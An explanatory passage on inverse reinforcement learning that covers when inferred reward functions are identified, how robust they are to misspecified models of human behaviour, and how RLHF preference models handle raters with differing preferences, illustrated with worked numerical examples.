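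Skalse and Abate's most encouraging result is that if a person really is Boltzmann-rational, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. This is because shaping moves the value of every policy by the same amount. A helper can pick any of these reward functions and still find the best course of action. The same is true of the entropy-based model.

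A person who always makes the best choice reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes chooses worse options. If a commuter can take the train, the bus or a bicycle and always takes the train, we can't tell from her record which of the other two she would prefer if the trains stopped running. If she had sometimes taken the others, we could have inferred this from how often she took each. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour generally doesn't determine the ranking of policies, except in a problem with one situation and two actions. It does determine which policies are best, but only if the record includes every action tied for best, which it won't if the person always settles ties the same way.

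### Two candidates that part ways

An invented example shows how the candidate reward functions can conflict. A person is in one of two places, A or B, and in each period can stay or move to the other. Staying in A is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Potential shaping, which moves reward between periods without changing behaviour, gives another reward function that fits equally well. The table uses a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A.

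| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original long-run value | Shaped long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Move from A | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Move from B | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

Under either reward function, staying in A has a long-run value 1.9 higher than moving, and moving from B has a long-run value 0.9 higher than staying. A Boltzmann-rational person with a noise parameter of 1 would therefore stay in A 87% of the time and leave B 71% of the time with either reward function.

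Now the door out of A jams, so anyone who tries to leave remains in A. Under the original reward function, staying earns 1 each period and trying the door earns nothing, so the person should stay. The shaped function gives 9 for each attempt, so under it the person should try the door every period. If the original function is the true one, a helper who relied on the shaped one would recommend the worst possible course of action in A.

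The 9 for moving from A offsets the penalties in B, where the person gets −1 for staying or −10 for leaving. With the door jammed, the person collects the 9 again and again without ever incurring those penalties. Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the problem by pointing out that the data determine the difference in value between always taking one action and always taking another. Starting from A, always staying is worth 10 and always moving is worth 0 under both reward functions, because the shaped rewards of 9 and −10 cancel out over time. Once the door jams, always trying to move is worth 0 under the original reward function and 90 under the shaped one.

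The analyst could try to avoid this by making rewards depend on the destination as well as the action. Someone would then receive the shaped reward of 9 for arriving in B, but not for staying stuck in A. Skalse and Abate define rewards this way and show that shaping then leaves preferences the same whatever the transition probabilities are. But the analyst can't infer the reward for trying the door and failing from the behaviour, because that never happened while the door worked.

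Even when every outcome does occur, behaviour reveals only the average reward over the places an action might lead. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 for all three landings, and another might give −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If each function also gives its same numbers with the signs reversed for leftward steps, and 0 for steps straight up or down, no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish the two. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first function makes going right the better choice, while the second favours going left.

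### How far apart the candidates can be

Skalse and Abate measure disagreement between reward functions with a distance that depends on the environment where they will be used. The calculation first removes differences that can't affect how policies rank in that environment, such as those from shaping. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. The worst-case regret from optimising one reward function when the other is true is low if and only if the distance is small.

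In the A and B example, the distance is 0 while the door works and about 0.86 once it jams. The second distance is below 1 because both reward functions still favour moving from B to A. Other pairs of candidates can be further apart. Any potential at B fits the behaviour, so the distance approaches 1 as one candidate's potential becomes very large and the other's very negative.

If the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single situation, the set of candidates always contains pairs whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1, whatever behaviour the analyst observed. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions do not affect what happens next.

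However, the results for small changes depend on extreme candidates. If the door jams only 1% of the time, the two recommendations in A differ only when the potential at B is above about 210. The reward for moving from A would then have to be at least 189, while the reward for staying there is 1. If an analyst knew that no two of the person's rewards differ by more than 19, they could rule out potentials above 10, and the recommendation would be safe as long as the door jammed less than about 19% of the time. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow every reward function, including absurd ones, so they show that the data alone can't guarantee a safe transfer, not that a transfer is likely to go wrong.

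Restricting the candidates can therefore help a great deal. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only one transition, no two of which differ by shaping. If the analyst knew that only one of the four actions in the table carried any reward, the original would be the only candidate left. But as they point out, such a restriction is useful only if the true reward function satisfies it.

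Shaping balances a reward now against a reward later at one particular discount factor, so the rewards no longer balance if that factor changes. Adding 450 to today's reward and subtracting 500 from tomorrow's leaves the total unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9, but adds 5 to it at 0.89. The gym-goer's 80% attendance has two possible explanations at a discount factor of 0.9. He may like exercise less than an evening at home, by 0.414, but value feeling better the next day, or he may simply enjoy exercise. If he stopped caring about tomorrow, he would go on 40% of evenings under the first explanation and 80% under the second.

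This also limits what a helper can do about impatience. A helper who thinks a smoker gives too little weight to his future health may want to plan for him with a higher discount factor than the smoker's own. But reward functions that explain his smoking equally well can lead to different plans under that higher discount factor.

### Which policy changes have a definite answer

Kalouptsidi and colleagues turn the test into a calculation, using the fact that, given the data, the rewards for one reference action determine those for every other action $a$:

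$$R_a = M_a R_0 + b_a,\qquad M_a=(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_0)^{-1}.$$

Here $R_0$ and $R_a$ list the rewards for the reference action and for action $a$ in each situation, $P_0$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $b_a$ comes from the transition probabilities and choice frequencies. A counterfactual is identified if the predicted behaviour stays the same whatever $R_0$ is. When only the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, this requires $M_a$ to stay the same for every action. With staying as the reference action in the A and B example, the matrix for moving is

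$$\begin{pmatrix}10&-9\\-9&10\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with a working door,}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-9&10\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with a jammed one.}$$

The top rows differ, so the prediction isn't unique. The analyst can find this out from the transition probabilities, without estimating any rewards.

Aguirregabiria proved the first positive result of this kind in 2010. When people choose between two actions over a limited number of periods, and a policy adds a known amount to their rewards, every reward function that fits their observed behaviour predicts the same response. Later researchers extended this result to problems with more actions and no final period. They also showed that the reward functions generally predict different responses when a policy changes the transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out when the predicted response is unique for almost any change to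 the model.

| Change | Is the predicted behaviour unique? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Multiplying every reward by the same number | Yes |
| Removing an option, with everything else unchanged | Yes |
| Cutting one kind of cost by a percentage | Generally not |
| Giving one group another group's rewards for only some actions | No |
| Giving one group another group's rewards for all actions | Yes, if both groups face the same transition probabilities |
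| Adding a new option | Only if its rewards and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor | Generally not |

Governments use both fixed amounts and percentages, so the difference matters in practice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, the firm can sell its equipment for 10 when it leaves, and operating has a fixed cost of 5.5. Choices alone don't reveal all three numbers, so researchers usually set either the resale value or the fixed cost to zero. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. The table shows what they predict for two entry subsidies that are equivalent at the true entry cost, a payment of 0.9 and a 10% cut. The firm starts outside the market at a time of low demand, when its chance of entering without a subsidy is 73.0%.

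| | True model | Resale value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry with a payment of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry with a 10% cut | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value from the payment | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain in the firm's value from the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The payment has the same effect in every version. The percentage cut, however, is worth more than 11 when the entry cost is 113.5 and acts as a small tax when entry appears to bring in money.

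Rust's study of Harold Zurcher has a similar weakness. Rust predicted how often Zurcher would replace engines if replacement became more expensive, assuming that it costs the same at any mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost can vary with mileage, the effect of a 10% rise can't be uniquely predicted. The effect of a rise by a known amount can be, but the analyst has to know that amount in units of reward. A price in dollars is enough only if the analyst also knows what a dollar is worth to the person.

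### Farmland and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found the problem in real data on American farmland. Each year a field's owner decides whether to plant crops, and planting costs depend on how long the field has been out of crops. The researchers estimated the owners' rewards in two ways. The first followed an earlier study by Scott and assumed that leaving a field out of crops has no switching cost, however long it has been out. The second replaced this assumption with data on land sales, treating a field's price as a measure of its long-run value to the owner.

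Both methods predicted that a permanent 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by a little under 6%. They disagreed about a policy that resembles a fertiliser tax. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover and reduces the need for fertiliser, so the researchers modelled the tax as an increase in the cost of replanting, equal to a tenth of what a fallow year saves. The method with the zero assumption predicted 32% more cropland, while the one with land prices predicted 16% less.

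Under the zero assumption, the estimated average cost of planting an acre is \$722 if the field had crops the year before and \$2,584 if it has had a year off. Leaving land fallow therefore seems to make planting much more expensive, so a tax based on the savings from it turns into a subsidy. When land prices are used instead, the two estimates are \$1,229 and \$1,119, which fits better with why farmers leave land fallow. A statistical test also rejected the zero assumption. The version with land prices is more believable, but it assumes that sale prices equal what land is worth to the people who farm it.

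The forecast for crop returns was safe because the researchers had assumed that rewards have one part proportional to observed returns and another for switching costs. The data determine how strongly owners respond to returns but not the level of the switching costs. This kind of assumption can even make the effects of some changes in transition probabilities predictable. In the simulated market, profits depend on demand in a known way, and all three versions of the model predicted the same behaviour when Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed how demand moves from year to year. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's results, which don't restrict the rewards in this way. There would still generally be no unique prediction for a change in how quickly fallow land becomes rough, because that change affects the part of the reward that the data leave open.

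### The same behaviour with different gains

We may be able to predict people's behaviour uniquely and still not know whether they are better off. If the commuter's journey becomes twice as long and this doubles both of her rewards, the gap between them grows from 1 to 2 and she takes the train on 88% of mornings, whether the rewards started at 1 and 0, at 11 and 10, or at −9 and −10. But her expected value, including what the econometric model counts as unobserved shocks, rises by 0.8 in the first case and by 10.8 in the second, and falls by 9.2 in the third, so we can't tell from her choices whether the longer journey is good or bad for her.

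Policies that add known amounts to the rewards pass the test for welfare as well as behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues also give a result for removing options, such as when a hospital stops offering a treatment. If nothing else changes, the analyst can again use the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward, work out how the person would choose from the remaining options, and get the correct change in the value of the person's policy.

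For the smoker, though, the candidate reward functions may all agree because of the behavioural model and not because of his behaviour. If an economist assumes that he never makes mistakes, taking cigarettes off the market can't make him better off, whatever his rewards are, so every reward function in the identified set will give that answer.

### Reporting the range of answers

When the candidate rewards give different answers, the analyst can report the range. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, provides a general method for dynamic discrete choice. If the answer is a single number, such as the average welfare effect of a policy, the possible answers form an interval. A computer finds its ends by searching for the smallest and largest answers among all the rewards that fit the data and the assumptions.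 The paper shows how the sets of possible answers shrink as restrictions are added, both in a simulation of firms entering and leaving a market and in a study of Colombian manufacturers' decisions to export.

The jammed-door example is simple enough to work out by hand. We want to know how often the person would choose to stay in A after the door jams. Each row of the table includes the restrictions from the rows above it.

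| Restriction on the immediate rewards | Chance of choosing to stay in A |
|---|---|
| None | Anything between 0% and 100% |
| Moving from A is no better than staying there | 50% to 100% |
| Moving from B is no better than moving from A | 50% to 73% |
| Moving is equally good from A and from B | 73% |

IRL researchers often call the identified set the *feasible reward set*, and an algorithm can aim to learn all of it instead of choosing one member. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known noise parameter, the members differ only by shaping, so one reward function that fits, together with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, describes the whole set. In the A and B example, apart from a constant added to every reward, the members differ only in the potential at B. With limited data, the analyst has to estimate the set. Skalse and Abate credit Metelli and colleagues (2023)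 with an analysis of how much data IRL needs.

An analyst who keeps the whole set of candidates can repeat the test for each new decision. In the example, the unrestricted candidates disagree about what to do in A when the door jams. If the analyst accepts that moving from A is no better in itself than staying there, staying is at least as good as trying the door under every remaining candidate. A helper could then recommend staying without knowing the potential at B, even though the predicted chance of staying still ranges from 50% to 100%.

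## Testing what happens when the model of the person is wrong

Keeping a set of candidates helps only if the behavioural model is right, so an analyst also needs to know how far an error in the model moves the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this question precise. As before, $g$ is the process that really produces the person's behaviour, and $f$ is the model that the analyst uses to work back from behaviour to rewards. The model is *robust* to $g$ if any reward function found in this way is close enough to the true one. In the 2023 paper, "close enough" means that the two have the same best policies or, on a stricter standard, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced these yes-or-no standards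 with the distance $d$ from the previous section, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. The model $f$ is then $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if

$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; d(R_1,R_2)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } R_1,R_2,$$

where $R_2$ is the person's reward function and $R_1$ is one that the analyst might infer. The definition adds two safeguards. The process $g$ must never produce behaviour that is impossible under $f$, and $f$ must meet the same standard when it is correct. Without the second safeguard, a model that predicts the same behaviour for two very different people could pass just because nobody following $g$ ever behaves that way.

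### Errors that do no harm

Suppose a commuter's noise parameter is 2 and the analyst assumes it is 1. The analyst will infer that every difference in value is twice as large as it really is, but the ranking of policies will be unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann model, a wrong noise level is the only error that always preserves the full ranking. A model that recovers the ranking when people follow it will also recover the ranking when they follow a different process if and only if each person still behaves as the model predicts for somebody with the same ranking. Under the Boltzmann model, people with the same ranking differ only in how consistently they choose.

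The noise level also has to be the same for all of a person's decisions. Suppose the train is worth 1 more than the bus to the commuter in the morning and 0.5 more in the evening. She is half asleep in the morning, with a noise parameter of 1, and alert in the evening, with a noise parameter of 3. She takes the train on 73% of mornings and 82% of evenings. An analyst who assumes a parameter of 1 throughout will infer that the train is worth 1 more in the morning and 1.5 more in the evening. A helper with one train ticket would give it to her for the evening, although she would gain twice as much from it in the morning.

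A helper with two tickets would make no mistake, because the analyst correctly identified the better option both times. If the analyst needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model is robust to any process that makes the best actions the most likely in every situation and gives every action some chance. For example, someone might take the best of three options 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, however good or bad they are. The analyst would correctly identify the favourite but wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good.

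This allows for a lot of carelessness, but not for mistakes a person makes more often than not, such as the smoker's daily cigarette if not smoking is worth more to him.

The Boltzmann model is not robust even to the smoothed version used in econometrics and entropy-based IRL. Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now, or move to a situation with ten options, each worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the smoothed formula gives the ten options a combined value of $0.9\ln 10\approx 2.07$, so the person moves about 75% of the time. An analyst using the ordinary Boltzmann formula, which uses only the value of the best later option, would wrongly infer that moving is better by 1.07.

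Inference that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any mistakes in a person's behaviour. It treats everything the person does as part of a best policy, so it interprets any mistake in the record as something the person wants.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any process that makes the best actions likeliest and gives every action some chance | A wrong noise level |
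| Entropy-based | A set with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

### Slightly wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change which policies look best. A year later, they proved that even a nearly correct value does not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had supposed in 2023. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one at all, the model is not $\varepsilon$-robust for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. The only exception is an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next. Wrong transition probabilities have the same consequence. Both results hold for all three models in the table and for most others that researchers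 might propose.

The proof again uses pairs of reward functions that fit the same behaviour but conflict once the discount factor changes. If two people with such rewards behave identically, the analyst has to give the same answer for both, and it can't be close to the truth for both.

A small error in the model of a person can become a large one, as an invented example shows. A woman takes an evening course 73% of the time when she has the chance, so its long-run value to her is 1 more than that of staying at home. The course brings her a reward of 500 a year later. Her true discount factor is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 450 today, so the effort must subtract 449 from the course's value. An analyst who knows about the reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 values it at 445 and infers that the effort subtracts 444. Suppose the course then becomes harder, so that the effort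 subtracts 3 more. A helper who combines the estimate of 444 with the correct discount factor will calculate that the course is still better than staying at home by 3, when it is now worse by 2.

The error in the estimated effort is the error in the discount factor times the later reward. For the gym-goer, whose later reward was only 2, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would shift the estimate by 0.02. The smoker is more like the woman on the course, because the harm from a serious illness may be many times larger than the pleasure of a cigarette.

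The gym-goer who overestimated the benefits of exercise was an example of wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate mention an algorithm that Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 to reduce the effect of this kind of error.

### A two-point error that reverses a preference

The analyst may also have every parameter right and still predict behaviour slightly wrongly. Suppose the commuter's noise parameter is 1 and the train is worth 0.04 more to her than the bus. According to the Boltzmann formula, she takes the train on 51% of mornings. If the train were worth 0.04 less, she would take it on 49%. Now suppose she prefers the train but actually takes it on only 49% of mornings, perhaps because she passes the bus stop first. The analyst would infer that she prefers the bus, because of an error of two percentage points.

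Skalse and Abate generalise this example. They call $g$ a $\delta$-*perturbation* of $f$ if the two always produce policies within a distance $\delta$ of each other when given the same reward function. A model is $\varepsilon$-robust to all such perturbations if and only if reward functions more than $\varepsilon$ apart always lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards produce small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and entropy-based models. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model is $\varepsilon$-robust to all $\delta$-perturbations, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any $\delta$ above 0. This is because if we shrink any reward function towards zero, it and its exact opposite eventually produce almost the same behaviour.

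Skalse and Abate describe this example as "not too concerning by itself", because it depends on reward functions close to zero, and few people may be so nearly indifferent to everything. But they prove that requiring a minimum size for the reward function as a whole does not remove the problem, since most of that size may have no effect on behaviour. Rewards of 10.04 for the train and 10 for the bus, for example, are not close to zero, yet they produce the same 51%, and swapping them produces 49%. The analyst needs a minimum for the differences in reward that do affect behaviour. If the rewards for the commuter's two options differed by at least 1, she would take the train on at least 73% of mornings or at most 27%, and only an error of at least 46 percentage points could reverse the inferred preference.

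Reversing a preference of 0.04 may do more harm than it seems to, because the Boltzmann formula measures rewards relative to the noise in a person's choices. Someone who picks each of two options about half the time may be nearly indifferent, or may care a great deal and choose badly. Patients using a confusing leaflet to decide between two treatments might pick the better one only 51% of the time, even if it would add years to their lives.

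Sampling error can have the same effect as a small error in the model. If the commuter's true probability of taking the train is 51%, there is about a 38% chance that she takes the bus more often than the train over 100 mornings. Over 10,000 mornings, the chance falls to about 2%. More data would not help if the bus stop on her way had lowered her probability of taking the train to 49%.

Restricting the possible rewards can also weaken the results on discount factors and transition probabilities. The restriction must cover both the true reward function and the ones that the analyst might infer, because for every true reward function there is a misleading one that fits the behaviour equally well. If only one transition can carry any reward, a wrong discount factor is harmless, but only because the best policy is then the same at every discount factor. To preserve the full ranking under the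 Boltzmann model, a restriction would have to ensure that a wrong discount factor changes behaviour only in ways that a wrong noise level could. Skalse and Abate conclude that restrictions leave the overall results mostly unchanged.

### When a better model guarantees better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters $\theta$, whose values the analyst chooses to make the observed behaviour most likely under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true process. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the true process to its probability under the model, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the two are identical.

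Hong and colleagues' first result is pessimistic. When actions can vary continuously, for any data set the person's true decision process can differ arbitrarily little from the model and still cause a very large error in the inferred parameters. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether high or low numbers bring more reward. She follows the Boltzmann formula, except that if $\theta$ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If she picks 1, the analyst infers that $\theta$ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data.

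They then prove that the error stays under control if both the true process and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. The average squared error in the parameters then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

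where $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true parameters and behaviour, $\tilde\theta$ holds the inferred parameters, and $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that the model predicts at the true parameters. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound.

Let $\theta$ be the gap by which the commuter prefers the train, and suppose the analyst knows that it lies between −2 and 2. The commuter responds to every gap as if it were two-thirds of its real size, but the analyst assumes that she responds to the full gap. If the real gap is 1, the divergence is 0.012. In this case $c$ is about 0.073, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.57. The analyst infers a gap of 0.67, so the actual error is 0.33.

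The condition on curvature fails if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They think the condition holds for many natural biases, but they warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a disastrous inference without noticing.

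The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that the error in the model grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. But with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 3.6. With a divergence that large, the model could assign a probability of less than 3% to something the person always does.

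### How fragile is the inference?

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this result. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They also don't establish whether strong log-concavity is common or rare. The distance between two lists of parameters is also a poor measure of how much the corresponding preferences differ.

The commuter illustrates the last objection. When she responds to only two-thirds of every gap, the inferred gap is wrong by 0.33, but the analyst still ranks the train above the bus, so the distance between the rankings is 0. If the analyst instead infers a gap of −0.04 when the true gap is 0.04, the error is only 0.08, but the ranking is reversed and the distance is 1. The second error is worse for a helper. But Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts reversing even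 a tiny preference as the worst possible error.

The theorems also set a demanding standard, because one pair of reward functions that breaks the rule is enough to make a model non-robust, even if the inference would work for almost everyone. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest asking instead whether the error is small with high probability, given some prior over reward functions. Like their results on changed environments, these theorems rule out a guarantee but don't show how often a small error in the model causes a large one in the rewards. Hong and colleagues accept that no one can guarantee how well the inferred rewards will work in an unknown environment, since some environments magnify small errors, so they measured the error in the parameters.

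### Experiments with known rewards

Researchers can measure the error in an inferred reward function only if they know the true one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people about their preferences does not solve this problem, since their answers may be biased too. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people, changing one part of the equation for long-run value at a time. Optimists, for example, overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and short-sighted people ignored rewards beyond a certain number of steps.

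The main test used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact kind and degree of a person's bias watched 3, 15 or 30 actions and calculated the probability of each reward function. For every bias except one, some degree of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality, provided that the observer saw enough actions. The exception was a bias that made people weigh gains and losses unevenly. With 30 actions, the observer learned most from optimists, then from people who treated all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then from Boltzmann-rational people with a noise parameter of 10.

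Biases help when they make people with different preferences behave differently. In a driving simulation, a rational driver did the same thing whether she preferred a high speed or a low one. A short-sighted driver began to overtake if she preferred a high speed and stayed in her lane if she didn't.

This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. An observer that ignored the behaviour would give the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64, if all were equally likely to begin with, but one that misreads the behaviour may become confident of something false and give the true function an even lower probability. The observer did better when it assumed the right kind of bias, with only a rough idea of its strength, than when it assumed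 noisy rationality. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once, including some that psychologists haven't yet discovered.

Hong and colleagues studied how the error in the inferred rewards grows with the error in the model of the person. On three grids of eight by four squares, a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava, or settled for a nearer stopping point worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The analyst assumed that the person was noisily optimal and had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal more often than they should have. Others were short-sighted and stopped early. On all three grids, small differences between the model and the behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value. The same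 was true in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the analyst had to infer the location of the pad.

Hong and colleagues also had ten people play a version of Lunar Lander, where they knew the true reward because they had set the task. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed near-optimal play would infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and mixed its behaviour into the near-optimal model in increasing proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the proportion of human behaviour grew.

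This is the best evidence that improving a model of real people improves the inferred rewards, but the test was fairly easy. The analyst had to infer only one number, and each new model moved straight towards the imitation of the players, which the researchers used as the true process. Someone improving a model in practice doesn't know which changes bring it closer to the truth, and may fix one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

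An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this error, and Skalse and Abate cite the paper as showing that the error can be catastrophic. Suppose the train is worth 1 more to the commuter than the bus, but the railway cancels it on 60% of mornings and the analyst doesn't know this. She takes the train on 73% of the mornings when it runs, which is 29% of all mornings. The analyst thinks she could have taken it every day, and so infers that she prefers the bus by 0.88. Her preference appears reversed if the railway cancels more than about 32% of trains.

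### Running a sensitivity check

An analyst can test a particular conclusion in a similar way. The analyst first identifies the decision that depends on the conclusion, since errors that leave the decision unchanged don't matter. The analyst then lists biases that might make the person depart from the assumed model, and picks a plausible reward function. For each bias, the analyst simulates someone with that bias and reward function, then infers rewards from the simulated behaviour as if the bias did not exist. The harm from ignoring the bias is the regret from acting on the inferred rewards, measured by the reward function that produced the behaviour. The analyst can then increase the bias step by step, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, and repeat the test with other reward functions to find how strong the bias must be before the decision changes.

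For a simple problem, the analyst can skip the simulation and reinterpret the observed behaviour under different assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and Gumbel shocks, the gym-goer's 80% attendance implied that exercise itself is worth 0.41 less to him than an evening at home. The table shows how the choice of model affects the answer to whether he would enjoy a gym session that had no later benefit.

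| Change to the model | Inferred advantage of exercise over staying at home | When the sign reverses |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.41 | |
| The discount factor is 0.8 | −0.21 | Below 0.69 |
| He expects to feel better after only 90% of visits | −0.23 | Below 77% |
| The shocks follow a normal distribution with the same spread | −0.27 | |
| He goes out of habit, without choosing, on 20% of evenings | −0.70 | Never |
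| He forgets about the gym on 5% of evenings | −0.13 | Above 7% |

The conclusion that he enjoys exercise less than staying at home holds under every change in the table, though only narrowly under some. Habit makes the conclusion stronger, because he then chooses the gym less often than his attendance suggests. Forgetting makes it weaker, and roughly twice a month would be enough to make it wrong. The friend should find out how often he forgets before relying on the conclusion.

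The check covers only the errors that the analyst thinks of, and testing them one at a time can be misleading. With a discount factor of 0.8, the sign would reverse if the person forgot on as few as 4% of evenings, although neither change would reverse it alone.

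## When the evidence is human ratings of AI outputs

Developers of language models ask people directly which of two answers to the same question is better, instead of relying on records like the gym-goer's attendance. They fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the language model further so that its answers score highly. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and companies used it or a close variant to build ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. But a rater's choice between two answers is also behaviour, so inferring a reward function from it still requires a behavioural model.

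The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $u(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the chance that a rater picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with a noise parameter of 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which is to find the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

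If raters follow this model and see everything the AI does, unlimited comparisons determine every answer's score up to a constant added to all of them, as with the commuter's choices. The constant doesn't affect which answer is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that for tasks with many steps, comparisons of complete runs likewise determine each run's total reward up to a constant. In practice, raters disagree with each other, miss much of what the AI did, and may not judge by total reward.

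### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot leave out the grant, which helps these users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

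Suppose 60% of the raters are richer and 40% poorer, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. The chatbot can offer essay tips or information about grants. Raters pick the tips 60% of the time, so the fitted score for tips is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. If the richer raters prefer tips by 1 unit of utility and the poorer ones prefer grants by 5, grants are better on average by 1.4. If the poorer raters prefer grants by only 0.5, tips are better on average by 0.4. Raters make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

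The fitted scores don't always match the majority's preferences either. Suppose the chatbot could also offer information about loans. The richer raters prefer tips to grants and grants to loans, while the poorer ones prefer grants to loans and loans to tips. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against tips | Against grants | Against loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
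| Grants | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Loans | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The last column is, up to rescaling, the *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by Borda count. Grants therefore come first, about 0.31 above tips, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer grants to tips, although only 40% do. The raters' preferences are the same as in the first example, and the order reversed because the developer added loans to the comparisons.

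Raters who understand this can exploit it. If the richer raters pretended to prefer loans to grants, the average for grants would fall to 40%, the average for loans would rise to 50%, and tips would rank first again.

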